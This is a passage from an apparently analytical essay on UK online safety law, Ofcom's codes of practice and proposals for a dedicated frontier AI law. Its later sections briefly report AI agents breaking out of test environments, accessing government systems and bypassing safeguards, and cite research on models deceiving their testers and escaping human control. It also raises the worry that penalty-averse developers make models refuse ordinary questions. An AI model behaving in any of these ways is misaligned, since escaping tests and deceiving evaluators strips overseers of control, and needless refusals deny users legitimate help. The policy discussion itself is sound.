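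Other people have even less access. Howse reports that Ofcom refused to give the Children's Commissioner the platforms' assessments of risks to children. The Commissioner, according to Howse, planned to use her statutory powers to get them. Campaigners therefore have to argue for a measure without seeing the documents that might show it is needed.

The dispute about age groups is one example. Section 12 refers to children "in different age groups", but Ofcom's draft code mostly treated everyone under 18 alike. Ofcom cited a lack of "independent evidence" on using age checks to separate younger children from older ones. The briefing pointed to changes that companies had already made under the Information Commissioner's separate code on age-appropriate design. Bunting answered that the worst material, such as content about suicide, is just as worrying for a 17-year-old as for a younger child.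 Dawes accepted that the approach was "not very nuanced". Parallel Parliament's *Protection of Children Codes of Practice* records one speaker objecting in the Lords that, without detail on age groups in the code, the safe harbour means services "do not really need to do it at all".

Woods and Walsh suggest lowering the threshold to an arguable case that a step suits its purpose, after which companies would measure the results. Nothing in the wording of section 13 or Schedule 4 prevents this. Ofcom does need some basis for its decisions, because a company facing a large bill could challenge a measure in court as irrational, but Ofcom can choose how far above that minimum to set the threshold. In the February 2025 debate, Wright asked the minister, Feryal Clark, whether the government accepted Ofcom's interpretation. She responded by discussing his separate proposal for a new parliamentary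 committee.

### Whether "safe by design" binds the codes

Section 1 creates no duty of its own, so the joint briefing overstates it by calling safety by design an "overarching duty within the Act". But several of the sections that section 1 helps to interpret support the campaigners. The children's duties apply "across all areas of a service" and extend to the design of "functionalities, algorithms and other features". Under section 11, a company must consider features that affect how much children use the service, and Parliament gave the example of content that plays automatically.

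Wright relies on section 11 because, he says, conversations with Ofcom suggested that it thought it could act only on harm from viewing individual pieces of bad content. Autoplay can harm a child by keeping her awake until three in the morning, even if every video is harmless. Ofcom does pay some attention to design. Its children's code has measures on recommendation algorithms, and Dawes said that Ofcom wanted to know what a 13-year-old girl sees after she has liked a few posts on Instagram. But those measures deal with how design spreads harmful content, and do much less about features that might be harmful whatever the content.

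The Online Safety Act Network's *Response to Ofcom Plan of Work 2026/7*, from February 2026, raises the same complaint. The technology secretary had made safety by design the first of his strategic priorities for online safety, to which Ofcom must have regard. Ofcom's draft plan did not mention the phrase, although it mentioned "growth" 17 times. Its online safety section did not mention AI or chatbots either, though a box elsewhere covered Ofcom's work on AI. Ofcom's leaders told the network that safety by design "ran through everything".

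Counting words is a poor way to find out what a regulator does. The network's criticism of Ofcom's formal reply to the minister is stronger. It calls the reply a "fairly thin collation" of existing work. On safety by design, Ofcom had offered a new network of researchers on children's online lives and promised to build its capacity to use data.

Some campaigners now want Parliament to change the law. In *Growing up in the online world* (2026), the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and removes images of child abuse, and other charities ask for an overarching duty of care and a requirement that all aspects of products be safe by design. The foundation also supported the 2025 briefing. Asking for a new duty weakens the earlier claim that section 1 already imposes one, because if it did, nobody would need to add it. The request may also mean that the charities have given up on persuading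 Ofcom.

### Whether companies must look for illegal content

Damian Collins, a former MP who chaired the parliamentary committee that examined the draft bill, disagrees with Ofcom about section 10. He told the Lords committee on 3 November 2026 that Ofcom's written evidence denied that platforms have any obligation to look proactively for illegal content. In his view, the Act "clearly says that there is a duty to prevent access". He said Parliament did not expect perfection but did expect companies to search for illegal content instead of waiting for complaints.

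The structure of section 10 supports him, because the duty to prevent people from encountering priority illegal content is separate from the duty to take illegal content down. If Parliament had wanted companies only to respond to complaints, the takedown duty would have been enough.

On the other hand, a company can help prevent people from encountering illegal content without scanning for it, for example by stopping strangers from messaging children or banning repeat offenders. Parliament also set special conditions on scanning. Bunting told the Lords committee that Ofcom cannot use the codes to require scanning tools in private communications. Under section 121, Ofcom can order a company to use accredited technology to find child abuse material, even in private spaces, but only once ministers have set minimum standards of accuracy. Parliament would hardly have needed this procedure if section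 10 already obliged every company to scan everything.

Collins contrasted the Act with a recent Canadian bill, the Safe Social Media Act, which he said expressly rules out any obligation to scan proactively. British legislators could have included a similar exclusion but did not. That is some evidence for his reading, but a court would give it little weight, because a foreign bill introduced years later shows almost nothing about what Parliament meant in 2023.

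The most plausible reading lies between the two. Section 10 requires a company to consider whether looking for illegal content is a proportionate way to prevent people from encountering it, but does not require every service to scan. For a large, risky service, looking will often be proportionate. The difference between Collins's reading and the one he attributes to Ofcom matters most when Ofcom has not yet written a measure. The illegal content duties took effect in March 2025, but Ofcom did not recommend hash matching for intimate images until May 2026. On Collins's reading, large platforms should have been looking for such images during those fourteen months, while on the other reading they had no obligation to.

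### Ofcom's reasons for its method

Ofcom had to work quickly. Dawes (2025), in *Publication of Protection of Children Statement*, pointed out that Parliament had given Ofcom 18 months from the passing of the Act to finish its first codes on illegal content and children, and that it had met the deadline. Ofcom published its first drafts less than two weeks after the Act became law, before it had the power to demand information from companies, so it drew on practices it could already observe and planned to add to them later.

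Sir Ian Cheshire, who chairs Ofcom, gave another reason in *The work of Ofcom* (2026), the transcript of a hearing of the Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee. "Until you have the code you cannot measure the response against it," he said, and without that measurement Ofcom cannot move to enforcement. Dawes describes the strategy as "bank and build", enforcing the existing measures while adding new ones. She has also said Ofcom would rather not produce another set of codes too quickly. Specific measures suit this approach because an inspector can see fairly easily whether a site has installed an age check, while judging whether a company has responded adequately to its own risks could take months.

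Woods gave the Lords committee a less flattering explanation. She noticed that Ofcom had concentrated on things the Act mentions explicitly, especially takedown systems and highly effective age checks. She had wrongly assumed that Ofcom would go further without "an explicit steer in the legislation", and wondered whether "the regulator was at sea". Supporters of broad duties, including Woods, hoped that a general duty would free the regulator from working through lists, but Ofcom has done most where Parliament wrote something close to a list.

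### How campaigners can contest Ofcom's reading

The most direct way to influence a code is to respond to Ofcom's consultation on it, but this takes a lot of work. Woods and Walsh put the illegal content consultation at more than 1,900 pages and the children's consultation at more than 1,300. Ofcom also sets the questions, which cover particular measures and leave little room to object to the whole approach.

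Consultations have nevertheless changed some measures. Dawes said that Ofcom's 2025 proposals contained many ideas from civil society, including the Molly Rose Foundation, a charity set up after the death of 14-year-old Molly Russell. Campaigners had listed livestreaming as a gap in February 2025, and Ofcom proposed limits on it that June. Companies respond to consultations too. According to the Children's Coalition for Online Safety's *Joint Statement on the Children's Online Safety Regime* (2025), Ofcom weakened the illegal content codes after pressure from the technology industry. The joint briefing cites a new qualification that companies need to take down illegal content only where this is "technically feasible".

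Joint statements such as the coalition's can press ministers as well as Ofcom. In April 2025 the coalition asked for an end to the safe harbour, new codes within twelve months and a joint committee of both Houses to oversee digital regulation. Section 49 still provides the safe harbour. Ofcom submitted its *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), on intimate images, to the minister about thirteen months after the statement. The government had already resisted a joint committee, and Clark had said select committees were a matter for Parliament.

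Critics in Parliament could try to have a code rejected, but most would rather have a weak code than none. They can instead table a "regret" motion in the House of Lords, which records disapproval without stopping the code. Lord Clement-Jones tabled one on the children's codes in May 2025. By the time the Lords debated it on 30 October, the codes had been in force for three months. The minister replied that the codes were "a starting point" and that Ofcom was already consulting on additions (Parallel Parliament, *Protection of Children Codes of Practice Debate*, 2025).

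Select committees can question Ofcom in public and over a longer period. The Lords committee heard from the Molly Rose Foundation, the children's charity NSPCC and 5Rights in September 2025, and put their criticisms to Dawes a month later. It opened a full inquiry in July 2026. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK online safety regime and regulator face new parliamentary scrutiny* that the inquiry would examine how Ofcom interprets the Act, as well as the regulator's pace and enforcement.

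The committee has already made Ofcom more open about the Act's shortcomings. In October 2025 Dawes was "quite reluctant" to publish recommendations for changing the Act. A year later Griffiths (2026), in *Evidence session follow-up*, sent the committee a list of possible changes on Ofcom's behalf, including quicker ways to restrict access to dangerous sites. All would strengthen enforcement, but none would alter the safe harbour or the evidence that a measure needs. The committee can recommend such changes, but neither Ofcom nor the government has to accept them.

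The Act also allows super-complaints, in which an eligible organisation complains to Ofcom that the features of online services, or the conduct of the companies running them, are causing significant harm. Ministers set out who may complain, and how Ofcom must assess complaints, in regulations that the Lords considered in July 2025 (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Ofcom must respond publicly, which makes it harder to overlook a risk that the codes omit. But the complaints are about the services, so campaigners cannot use them directly to challenge Ofcom's reading of the law. The Online Safety Act Network also objects that the process leaves underfunded charities to do work that companies should do. No super-complaint appears to have changed a code so far.

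Only a court can settle what the Act means. In a judicial review, a judge considers whether a public body acted lawfully, and can quash a decision that rests on a legal mistake. Judges could rule on the meaning of Schedule 4, the effect of section 1 and the scope of section 10. They would be much less willing to intervene over how Ofcom weighed costs against harm or how much evidence it wanted, because Parliament left those judgements to Ofcom.

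No campaign group appears to have taken Ofcom to court over its reading of the codes. Litigation is expensive, and a charity that won might leave children with no code while Ofcom wrote another. The possibility of a challenge has probably still made Ofcom more cautious. Clark told the Commons that Ofcom had consulted at length to make the codes "as proofed against judicial review as possible". The likeliest challengers are companies, which have more money and would argue that Ofcom had asked for too much. The threat therefore tends to push Ofcom towards measures with plenty of evidence behind them. Claimants must normally act within three months of a decision, so the time for challenging the first codes has long passed. Both sides will have another opportunity with the codes now before Parliament.

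## The view that the duties are too vague

Civil liberties groups, some internet lawyers and many people who run small websites think Parliament left Ofcom and the companies too much to decide, which is the opposite of the children's charities' complaint. They say nobody can be sure in advance what the law requires, so companies protect themselves by restricting lawful material. According to EFF, an American digital rights group, more than 550,000 people had petitioned Parliament by December 2025 to repeal or reform the Act. In September 2026 Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group, called for a review of online safety and speech laws in *Campaigners urge Burnham to review UK's "anti free speech laws"* (2026), and Nadine Dorries, a former minister in the government that introduced the bill, backed the call. Big Brother Watch gave evidence to the Lords committee's inquiry on 10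 November.

### Why the law has to be foreseeable

Smith defends detailed codes by appealing to foreseeability, the principle that people should be able to predict what the law requires of them. Without it, an official can decide after the event what the law meant, and interpret it more harshly for people he dislikes. Smith suspects that some people would like to hand Ofcom a "litigation-proof cudgel" to use on any technology company that displeases them. He insists that even unpopular companies are entitled to know the rules.

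Foreseeability matters more when a law affects speech. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive and share information and ideas. A state may restrict that freedom only if the restriction is "prescribed by law", serves a legitimate aim such as protecting health, and is necessary in a democratic society. In *Sunday Times v United Kingdom* (1979), the European Court of Human Rights held that a restriction is "prescribed by law" only if people can foresee the consequences of their actions to a reasonable degree, with legal advice if necessary. The court also accepted that many laws are inevitably somewhat vague, so Article 10 does not rule out all broad duties.

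Smith points out that the Online Safety Act involves three parties, because the regulator, Ofcom, puts pressure on the company, which then acts on the user's posts. A factory owner can install a guard rail without restricting anyone's speech, but a platform that reduces its legal risk may do so at the expense of someone's freedom of expression.

If a platform expects to lose £100 in penalties when it wrongly leaves up a harmful post, and 10p in advertising when it wrongly blocks a harmless one, it will save money by blocking any post with more than about a one in a thousand chance of being harmful. Nearly all the posts it blocks could be harmless, and the people who wrote them or wanted to read them would bear most of the loss.

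### Lawful posts behind age checks

A week after the children's duties took effect in July 2025, BBC's *Some Gaza and Ukraine posts blocked under new age checks* reported that companies were restricting a wide range of material of public interest. Irandoost and Parry describe the examples in *Unintended consequences of the Online Safety Act for lawful participation*. X restricted a video of a man searching rubble in Gaza for his family, although it showed no bodies or graphic images. It applied the same restriction to footage of an unmanned drone exploding over Ukraine, although the explosion hurt nobody. It also restricted a parliamentary speech about grooming gangs that anyone could watch on Parliament's own website.

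Reddit required age checks for people who reached some discussion boards about the two wars through search engines. 404 Media's *UK Users Need to Post Selfie or Photo ID* names r/UkraineWarFootage among the affected communities. X lifted the warning on the Gaza video after the BBC contacted it.

Vague drafting does not explain these examples well. Section 62 describes the violent material that services must protect children from, mainly depictions of serious violence against a person or of serious injury in graphic detail. Footage of a drone with nobody on board is clearly outside that description. X may have relied on software that could recognise war footage but not determine what it showed. A more precise definition would not have corrected the software or given X more reason to avoid blocking too much. Some precise rules would make mistakes more likely. For instance, a one-hour deadline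 for blocking violent videos would leave moderators less time to check them.

Open Rights Group's *How to Fix the Online Safety Act*, published in May 2025, gives more weight to companies' incentives. The group, which campaigns for digital rights, accuses Ofcom of encouraging a "bypass strategy", in which companies restrict more than the law requires to avoid the risk of breaking it. For example, a company whose own rules ban a whole topic never has to judge whether a particular post is illegal. The group wants Ofcom to drop this approach, set thresholds for judging whether content is illegal, and require human review. It also wants Parliament to let users challenge removals in a lower court, through a process like the one in the EU's Digital Services Act.

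These proposals would give companies more reason to avoid over-blocking, which precise definitions alone would not. But the group also wants companies to test whether each restriction is "necessary" and "proportionate", terms at least as open to interpretation as anything in section 10. Part of its remedy is therefore another set of broad standards, chosen to protect users.

The Act already contains some protection. Section 21 requires services to handle certain complaints from users, including people wrongly judged to be under age, and section 22 requires companies to have "particular regard" to freedom of expression. Irandoost and Parry suggest that Ofcom consider making the largest services publish how many complaints they uphold. In the EU, where platforms must report such figures, users appealed against 165 million moderation decisions in two years and platforms reversed 30% of them,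 or about 50 million. The 30% figure cannot be applied to all decisions, because people mostly appeal when they think they have a good case. Still, appeals on that scale correct many errors that clearer drafting would not have prevented.

### Forums run by volunteers

The government's impact assessment for the bill, which Smith cites, estimated that 100,000 providers worldwide would be in scope. About 25,000 of them were in the UK, and 80% of those were businesses with fewer than ten employees. The Act also covers forums run by volunteers. Smith argues that a law designed with algorithmic social media in mind is unlikely to suit the great majority of the services it covers.

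Westminster Brief's *Online Safety Act 2023 Repeal*, a transcript of a Commons debate in December 2025, gives the example of RTG, a football forum. Its administrator told an MP that he had nearly shut it down when the Act came into force, and still had not ruled that out. He complained that Ofcom had issued thousands of pages of guidance, which a technology company's compliance team could read but volunteers could not. Ofcom has offered small services a digital toolkit to help them. Big companies can also afford to challenge Ofcom's demands in court. Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands* reports one such challenge, which the three companies lost.

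In March 2025, Open Rights Group's *Free expression online* reported that "dozens" of small, harmless sites were closing. That is a tiny share of 20,000, and Gilbert (2025), in *Should the government repeal the Online Safety Act?*, concludes that the worries about small forums have substance but that critics overstate them. However, the number of closures leaves out forums that nobody started for fear of the law. Open Rights Group also reports that many community groups feel forced to move to the big social media platforms, even though the law is aimed largely at those platforms.

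A precise rule would have helped small forums more clearly than it would have helped users of X. If Parliament had exempted every service with fewer than, say, 10,000 users, the administrator of a small forum could have checked one number to see that the forum was exempt. But a size limit would also exempt a small forum that encourages suicide, and ministers of both main parties have worried about small, dangerous sites. Requiring exempt sites to be low-risk would solve that, but somebody would have to judge the risk. The Act already allows the Secretary of State to exempt a type of user-to-user service if the risk of harm from it is low. Ministers could therefore help many small forums without a new Act, but they would have to judge the risk themselves.

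### Wikipedia and the exact threshold

Services in Category 1 have the most extensive duties under the Act. Parliament required ministers to define the category by user numbers and features. Regulations of February 2025 cover any user-to-user service with more than 34 million monthly UK users and a "content recommender system". They also cover a service with more than 7 million users if it has such a system and lets users forward or share posts. The aim was to include services where posts can go viral.

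The regulations set exact user numbers, but define a recommender system as one that, using algorithms, determines or "otherwise affects" how users may come across each other's content. Wikipedia has about 26 million UK users a month. Volunteers check its new articles with a tool called the New Pages Feed, which filters and sorts them by algorithm. Few readers see the tool, but on a literal reading it might count as a recommender system.

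Category 1 services must let adults filter out content from people who have not verified their identity. Wikipedia's articles have many authors, often anonymous. The first sentence of its article on Queen Elizabeth II combines edits by eleven people, so removing the unverified contributions would leave gibberish. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, said it might have to cut its UK readership by about three-quarters to get below the Category 1 threshold.

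In 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation and an anonymous volunteer editor challenged the regulations in the High Court. The judge, Johnson (2025), dismissed the claim that August in *Wikimedia Foundation v Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology*. He accepted that the criteria were "not perfect", but nobody had put forward a worked-out alternative that was better. He held that a policymaker may reasonably choose a broad measure that catches some harmless cases and misses some harmful ones.

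The judge did not decide whether Category 1 duties would breach the foundation's Article 10 rights, because neither side had asked him to rule on whether Wikipedia was in that category. But he warned that his decision was not a "green light" for a regime that would significantly impede Wikipedia. He added that if Wikipedia could not continue to operate, ministers might have to consider amending the regulations or creating an exemption.

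Ofcom's *Register of categorised services*, published in July 2026, lists eleven services in Category 1. Wikipedia is instead on a list of "emerging" services, which have no extra duties. Since Wikipedia has far more than 7 million users, Ofcom must have concluded that it lacks at least one of the two features in the sense the regulations intend. The foundation's counsel, Bradley-Schmieg (2026), in *Wikipedia escapes Category 1 designation under the UK Online Safety Act*, attributes the decision to "a novel reading of the law". He wants a permanent exemption because Ofcom could reassess Wikipedia at any time.

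The case weakens the argument for precise rules. In July 2024 officials told ministers that the thresholds might catch Wikipedia, and a minister accepted them "reluctantly" because the Act left her little choice. Ofcom's freedom to interpret the definition spared Wikipedia. Johnson noted that legislators usually set rigid boundaries when officials must make a very large number of decisions, as with welfare benefits, but Category 1 was likely to contain fewer than twenty services. Parliament could have let Ofcom judge each one. Kaplow's reasoning about rules and standards supports the same conclusion, since a rule that settles so few cases saves little.

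Flexibility produced a sensible result for Wikipedia, but the foundation waited more than sixteen months after ministers made the regulations to learn where it stood, and it still cannot rely on the answer.

### How much certainty a code supplies

Defenders of broad duties reply that codes of practice provide the certainty that the duties lack. This is largely right for a company with compliance staff, because the safe harbour protects companies that follow the code. The delay in writing the first codes also did not leave companies with unclear obligations, since the main duties took effect only when the codes did.

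The reply is weaker for volunteers, who get that certainty only if they can find the parts of Ofcom's guidance that apply to them. It fails almost completely for users, because a code can make the law foreseeable for a company without making it foreseeable for the people whose speech it affects. Ofcom's code sets out what a platform must do to satisfy Ofcom, but a platform can follow it and still block far more than the law requires. A journalist posting from Gaza therefore cannot look up whether X will hide her video.

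Smith doubts that amendments will fix the Act, because he thinks its foundations are defective. He suggests that Britain may be heading for a cycle "veering between flexibility and prescription", in which each approach disappoints people and Parliament returns to the other. The government's planned ban on social media for under-16s fits his account. A minister said it would cover platforms that exist for online interaction, let users post material and have "an algorithm". A great many websites use an algorithm of some kind, and the culture secretary has suggested that the ban might extend to online marketplaces with messaging, so the definition may still be vague even though it sounds more specific than a duty of care.

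Britain moved towards a general duty in workplace safety in 1974 and away from principles in financial regulation after 2008. The 1974 Act has survived, so a move towards general duties is not always reversed. One reason the Act has lasted may be that making factories safer does not require restricting what people say.

### A duty to prevent "catastrophic" harm

Suppose Parliament required AI developers to take proportionate steps to prevent "catastrophic" harm. It could define "catastrophic" by a number of deaths or an amount of damage, but developers would still not know which steps were enough. The mine owner in *Edwards* could draw on long experience of roof falls, but a regulator writing a code for AI would have much less experience of catastrophes to draw on. After a disaster, almost any precaution the developer had left out would look proportionate.

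Users could also lose out. A developer worried about penalties might make its model refuse ordinary questions about viruses or computer security, including those from medical students and engineers. A list of forbidden answers would not necessarily prevent this, because the developer would still risk more by answering a dangerous question than by refusing a harmless one.

Other objections would be weaker. Few companies build the most capable models, and most of them can afford lawyers, so the volunteer forum's problem would rarely arise. A regulator could also assess each company individually, as Ofcom might have done for Category 1. If Parliament instead chose a numerical threshold, such as the computing power used to train a model, it could repeat the mistake it made with Wikipedia by covering harmless models and missing dangerous ones.

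Critics of vague duties would probably prefer obligations that anyone can check, such as publishing a safety plan, running specified tests before release and reporting serious incidents by a deadline. They would also want the regulator to explain what it expects before it can fine anyone for failing to prevent a catastrophe. Checkable obligations would be fairer to developers and easier to enforce. But Robens found that in most reported factory accidents nobody had broken a specific regulation. Similarly, a developer could pass every required test and still release a dangerous model.

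## The view that frontier AI needs a law of its own

The disputes over the Online Safety Act concern services the public already uses. Some researchers, peers and MPs want the law to apply earlier, to the companies that build the most capable AI models, through a dedicated statute, a dedicated regulator or both. IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* notes that the 2026 King's Speech did not mention the legislation Labour had promised. Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC on 6 December 2026 that a British law could lead to the country losing access to the newest models.

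The argument for a dedicated law has four steps:

1. A general-purpose model belongs to no industry, so no existing regulator answers for it.
2. Its gravest risks, such as help with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, arise at the developer, before any product reaches an industry.
3. Nobody can undo some of these harms afterwards.
4. The law must therefore bind developers before they release a model.

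### A model that belongs to no sector

In November 2025, Baroness Lloyd, a technology minister, defended Britain's reliance on existing sector regulators by telling the Lords that "AI is already regulated in the UK" and that regulators can tailor their approach. *AI regulation in the UK*, a guide by the law firm Bird & Bird that quotes her, points out that foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build products, cross all sectors. The same model can suggest a diagnosis to a doctor, sift job applications for a recruiter and find security flaws in a company's website for a criminal. The medicines regulator may have authority over the model's use in diagnosis, but it has no general remit over the model.

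Soon after the 2023 white paper, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society, published *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023). It proposed three tests for British regulation (coverage, capability and urgency) and found "significant gaps" in coverage. *How to regulate AI without an AI specific law*, a summary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, lists some of the gaps: no regulator comprehensively monitors recruitment and employment, and an uneven network of bodies oversees education and policing. The institute also warned that by the time the government's framework was running, companies would have built risky models into everyday products and bad practices would be harder to fix.

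The Ada Lovelace Institute would keep the existing regulators, data protection law and the Equality Act, but asks for new powers, resources and a statutory footing to tie them together. Holmes (2026), in *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now*, goes further and calls for an AI bill, because the present approach burdens regulators that lack the expertise and tools to cope.

These gaps are real, but most of them concern how AI is used. An employer that rejects applicants with a biased screening tool may be using a cheap, ordinary model. A law on frontier developers would do nothing for those applicants, who need a regulator for recruitment.

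Electricity, like AI, belongs to no single sector, and Britain controls its dangers largely through the rules for workplaces, buildings and appliances. The Commons science committee took a similar view of AI in May 2024. According to Wired-GOV's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, it endorsed the sectoral approach but wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if regulators' powers fell short. The comparison with electricity works for a doctor or recruiter using AI but works badly for a thief, who has no licence, employer or product label through which a sector regulator could influence what the model does for him.

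### Risks that begin at the developer

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes the future risks that worry supporters of a dedicated law. A model might explain how to acquire a biological weapon. It might become so good at deceiving people that its developer could no longer test it reliably. Autonomous agents might copy themselves, acquire resources and escape human control. Dangerous abilities can also appear unexpectedly during training, so a developer may have a dangerous model before it has a product. Anyone who steals the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, can get around its safeguards without paying for the training.

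Some of this has already happened. In November 2026 a committee of British MPs, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, recorded in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that AI agents had broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. The Australian government proposed a new regulator after an agent accessed a Medicare data portal, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. The British committee lists ten gaps in the current arrangements, and several concern what happens inside a developer. These include the lack of statutory access to models, independent checks on safety claims, controls on training and internal use, safety evidence before release, and a power to stop. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, said when it opened its inquiry in October that "we cannot allow AI companies freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control".

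Sceptics can answer that using a model to hack a hospital is already a crime, and that society can often defend itself better downstream of the model. Hospitals can fix their software, and companies that sell custom DNA can screen orders. These defences work whichever model the attacker uses, including a foreign one that no British statute would reach. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, accepts part of this argument, proposing both a regulator for the most advanced AI and separate defences against the risks from specialised biological design tools.

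Downstream defences are a good reason not to rely on a frontier law alone. But they protect much less against an agent that breaks out during a test, because there is no criminal user to deter and the developer is best placed to prevent the breakout. The case for regulating developers is therefore stronger for loss of control than for misuse.

### Harm that nobody can take back

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can change or withdraw it. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy, and no regulator can recall them. This is why the business committee includes stronger safeguards for irreversible release among the ten gaps it lists. A pandemic that began with a model's advice would be equally hard to reverse.

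Fines and lawsuits work poorly against harm on this scale. Suppose a company worth £100 billion takes a one in a thousand chance of causing £10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is £10 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only £100 million. It would therefore have reason to spend only about a hundredth of what the risk justifies on prevention. Raising the maximum fine would not help, because the company could not pay it. Schuett and colleagues make the same point without the figures, warning that the costs may exceed what developers can pay in compensation.

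Most harm from AI is not irreversible, however. If a hosted chatbot gives bad advice, its developer can often correct the chatbot within days. Delaying every model to guard against rare disasters would also delay useful ones. Irreversibility is therefore a much stronger argument for strict duties on models with particular dangerous abilities and on open releases than for a general law on AI.

### Binding developers before release

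Some proposals would require developers only to disclose information before release, while others come close to requiring a licence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes one of the strictest proposals. Only developers that submit to oversight could train potentially risky frontier systems, and governments could make access to the newest chips conditional on taking part. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *New rules?* (2024) suggests an approach to AI products similar to medicines regulation, in which officials assess safety and efficacy.

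One objection is that nobody yet knows what to require. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for MPs, reports continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. A law that specified this year's tests might require developers to keep running them long after the tests had stopped finding anything.

Another risk is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. In a 2024 Lords debate (Parallel Parliament, *Large Language Models and Generative AI*), one speaker warned that big companies might lobby for rules that benefit them at others' expense. Legislators can reduce this risk by exempting smaller firms. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two American congressmen proposed in July 2026, would scale its requirements to the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to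 set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that any threshold is a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what people can measure. Exemptions also don't prevent a subtler form of capture. A body that oversees only a handful of companies, and learns most of what it knows from them, may be easier to capture than a regulator like Ofcom, which deals with several industries.

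A new regulator could also duplicate the work of existing ones. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI Framework* that a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. But he proposes a single federal statute that overrides state laws, so he objects only to having several. In Britain the overlap should be manageable if the regulators ask different questions. For a medical chatbot built on a frontier model, a frontier regulator could ask whether the model helps people make weapons, and the medicines regulator could ask whether the chatbot gives sound medical advice.

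Reynolds's objection is the hardest for supporters of a British law to answer. He said that a legal step that lost Britain access to frontier models "would be counterproductive", since developers build the most advanced models first in the United States and then in China (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*). *From Turing to Tomorrow* considers a related difficulty, that the Trump administration might treat foreign rules for American models as overreach. It responds to the worry about growth by arguing that AI is important enough to need prudent rules.

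The strength of Reynolds's objection depends on what the law would require. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have already enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A developer that prepares documents to comply with those laws would lose little by also sending them to the British government. If Britain instead required approval before each model's release, a developer might well release the model only in other countries.

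### When to write principles and when to write rules

Schuett and colleagues offer the most developed answer to the objection that rules would be premature. They ask mainly how much is known about the risk, whereas Kaplow asked mainly how often people would use a rule. They also argue that legislators should decide how specific to make each requirement individually, and do so separately for legislation, regulations and voluntary standards, which usually become more detailed in that order.

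They propose four questions to set the maximum level of detail:

- How well do people understand the risk?
- Is it clear what behaviour would reduce it?
- How important is legal certainty?
- How closely do the companies' incentives match the public's?

Who should supply the detail also depends on each body's expertise and incentives, how easily it can update its requirements, and whether anyone above it can oversee what it does.

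They apply the questions to nine safety practices that the British government described in 2023. Testing for dangerous capabilities should stay a broad requirement, because the methods are new and the developer's staff know best how to draw out what a model can do. Requirements to report to the government can already be specific, because officials know roughly what information they need and companies have commercial reasons to hold it back. Security falls in between, since the right measures depend on technical details but national security experts know a lot about similar threats.

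The overall recommendation is to begin mostly with principles, have regulators and independent experts watch developers closely, and urgently build regulators' expertise. Developers might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough. Some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. The law should become more detailed as good practice emerges.

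Schuett and colleagues admit that this approach depends on seven assumptions. They assume that the risks are poorly understood, that safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices. They also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public's, that regulators lack expertise and information, that regulators can still judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules, and that developers can cope with uncertainty. They concede that a more detailed approach might be better if any of these is wrong.

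The assumption about judging practices is the most doubtful. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, but a safety case can fail because it omits a danger, and an inspector has to know enough to notice the omission. Their own account of testing adds to the doubt, because if only the developer's staff really know how to draw out a model's abilities, a regulator cannot easily tell from the results whether the staff tried hard enough. Under weak supervision, broad principles would amount to self-regulation, which the same authors reject. The whole scheme therefore depends on the recommendation to build expertise, and a government would need to hire the experts before passing the principles.

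The framework avoids the main problem with the Online Safety Act's safe harbour. Schuett and colleagues would keep even the voluntary standards fairly abstract at first, so a developer could not complete a list of measures and stop there.

Later proposals have taken up different parts of the idea. *From Turing to Tomorrow* builds directly on it and recommends principles-based requirements that a regulator can adapt as the technology changes. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* would have expert authorities, rather than the statute, set thresholds, evaluation metrics and reporting formats. American legislators have concentrated on transparency and incident reporting, where Schuett and colleagues already favour specific rules.

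### Three separate choices

People who argue for or against "an AI law" often treat three choices as one: whether duties should be broad or detailed, whether an existing or a new regulator should enforce them, and whether they should apply to models or to uses. The four-step argument mainly concerns the third. It gives a reason to regulate some models, but a legislature that accepted it could still choose broad or detailed duties and an existing or a new regulator.

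In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights criticises fragmented regulation and calls for a single new regulator and a law whose requirements grow stricter as the risk of a use rises. Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, reports that the regulator would cover the whole AI supply chain, including developers.

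| Law or proposal | Duties | Regulator | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Safety Act | Broad, with detailed codes | Existing | Uses |
| California's frontier AI law | Mostly specific | Existing | Models |
| *From Turing to Tomorrow* | Broad | New | Models |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights | Stricter for riskier uses | New | Uses and the supply chain |

A country can also change one choice and keep the others. American regulators at first gave nuclear power stations detailed requirements. These failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and many people thought them too burdensome. From the 1990s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission moved towards principles without handing over to a new body. In comparing this with AI, Schuett and colleagues caution that the early nuclear regulators knew more than the industry, because the American military had developed the technology,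 whereas AI companies know more than regulators.

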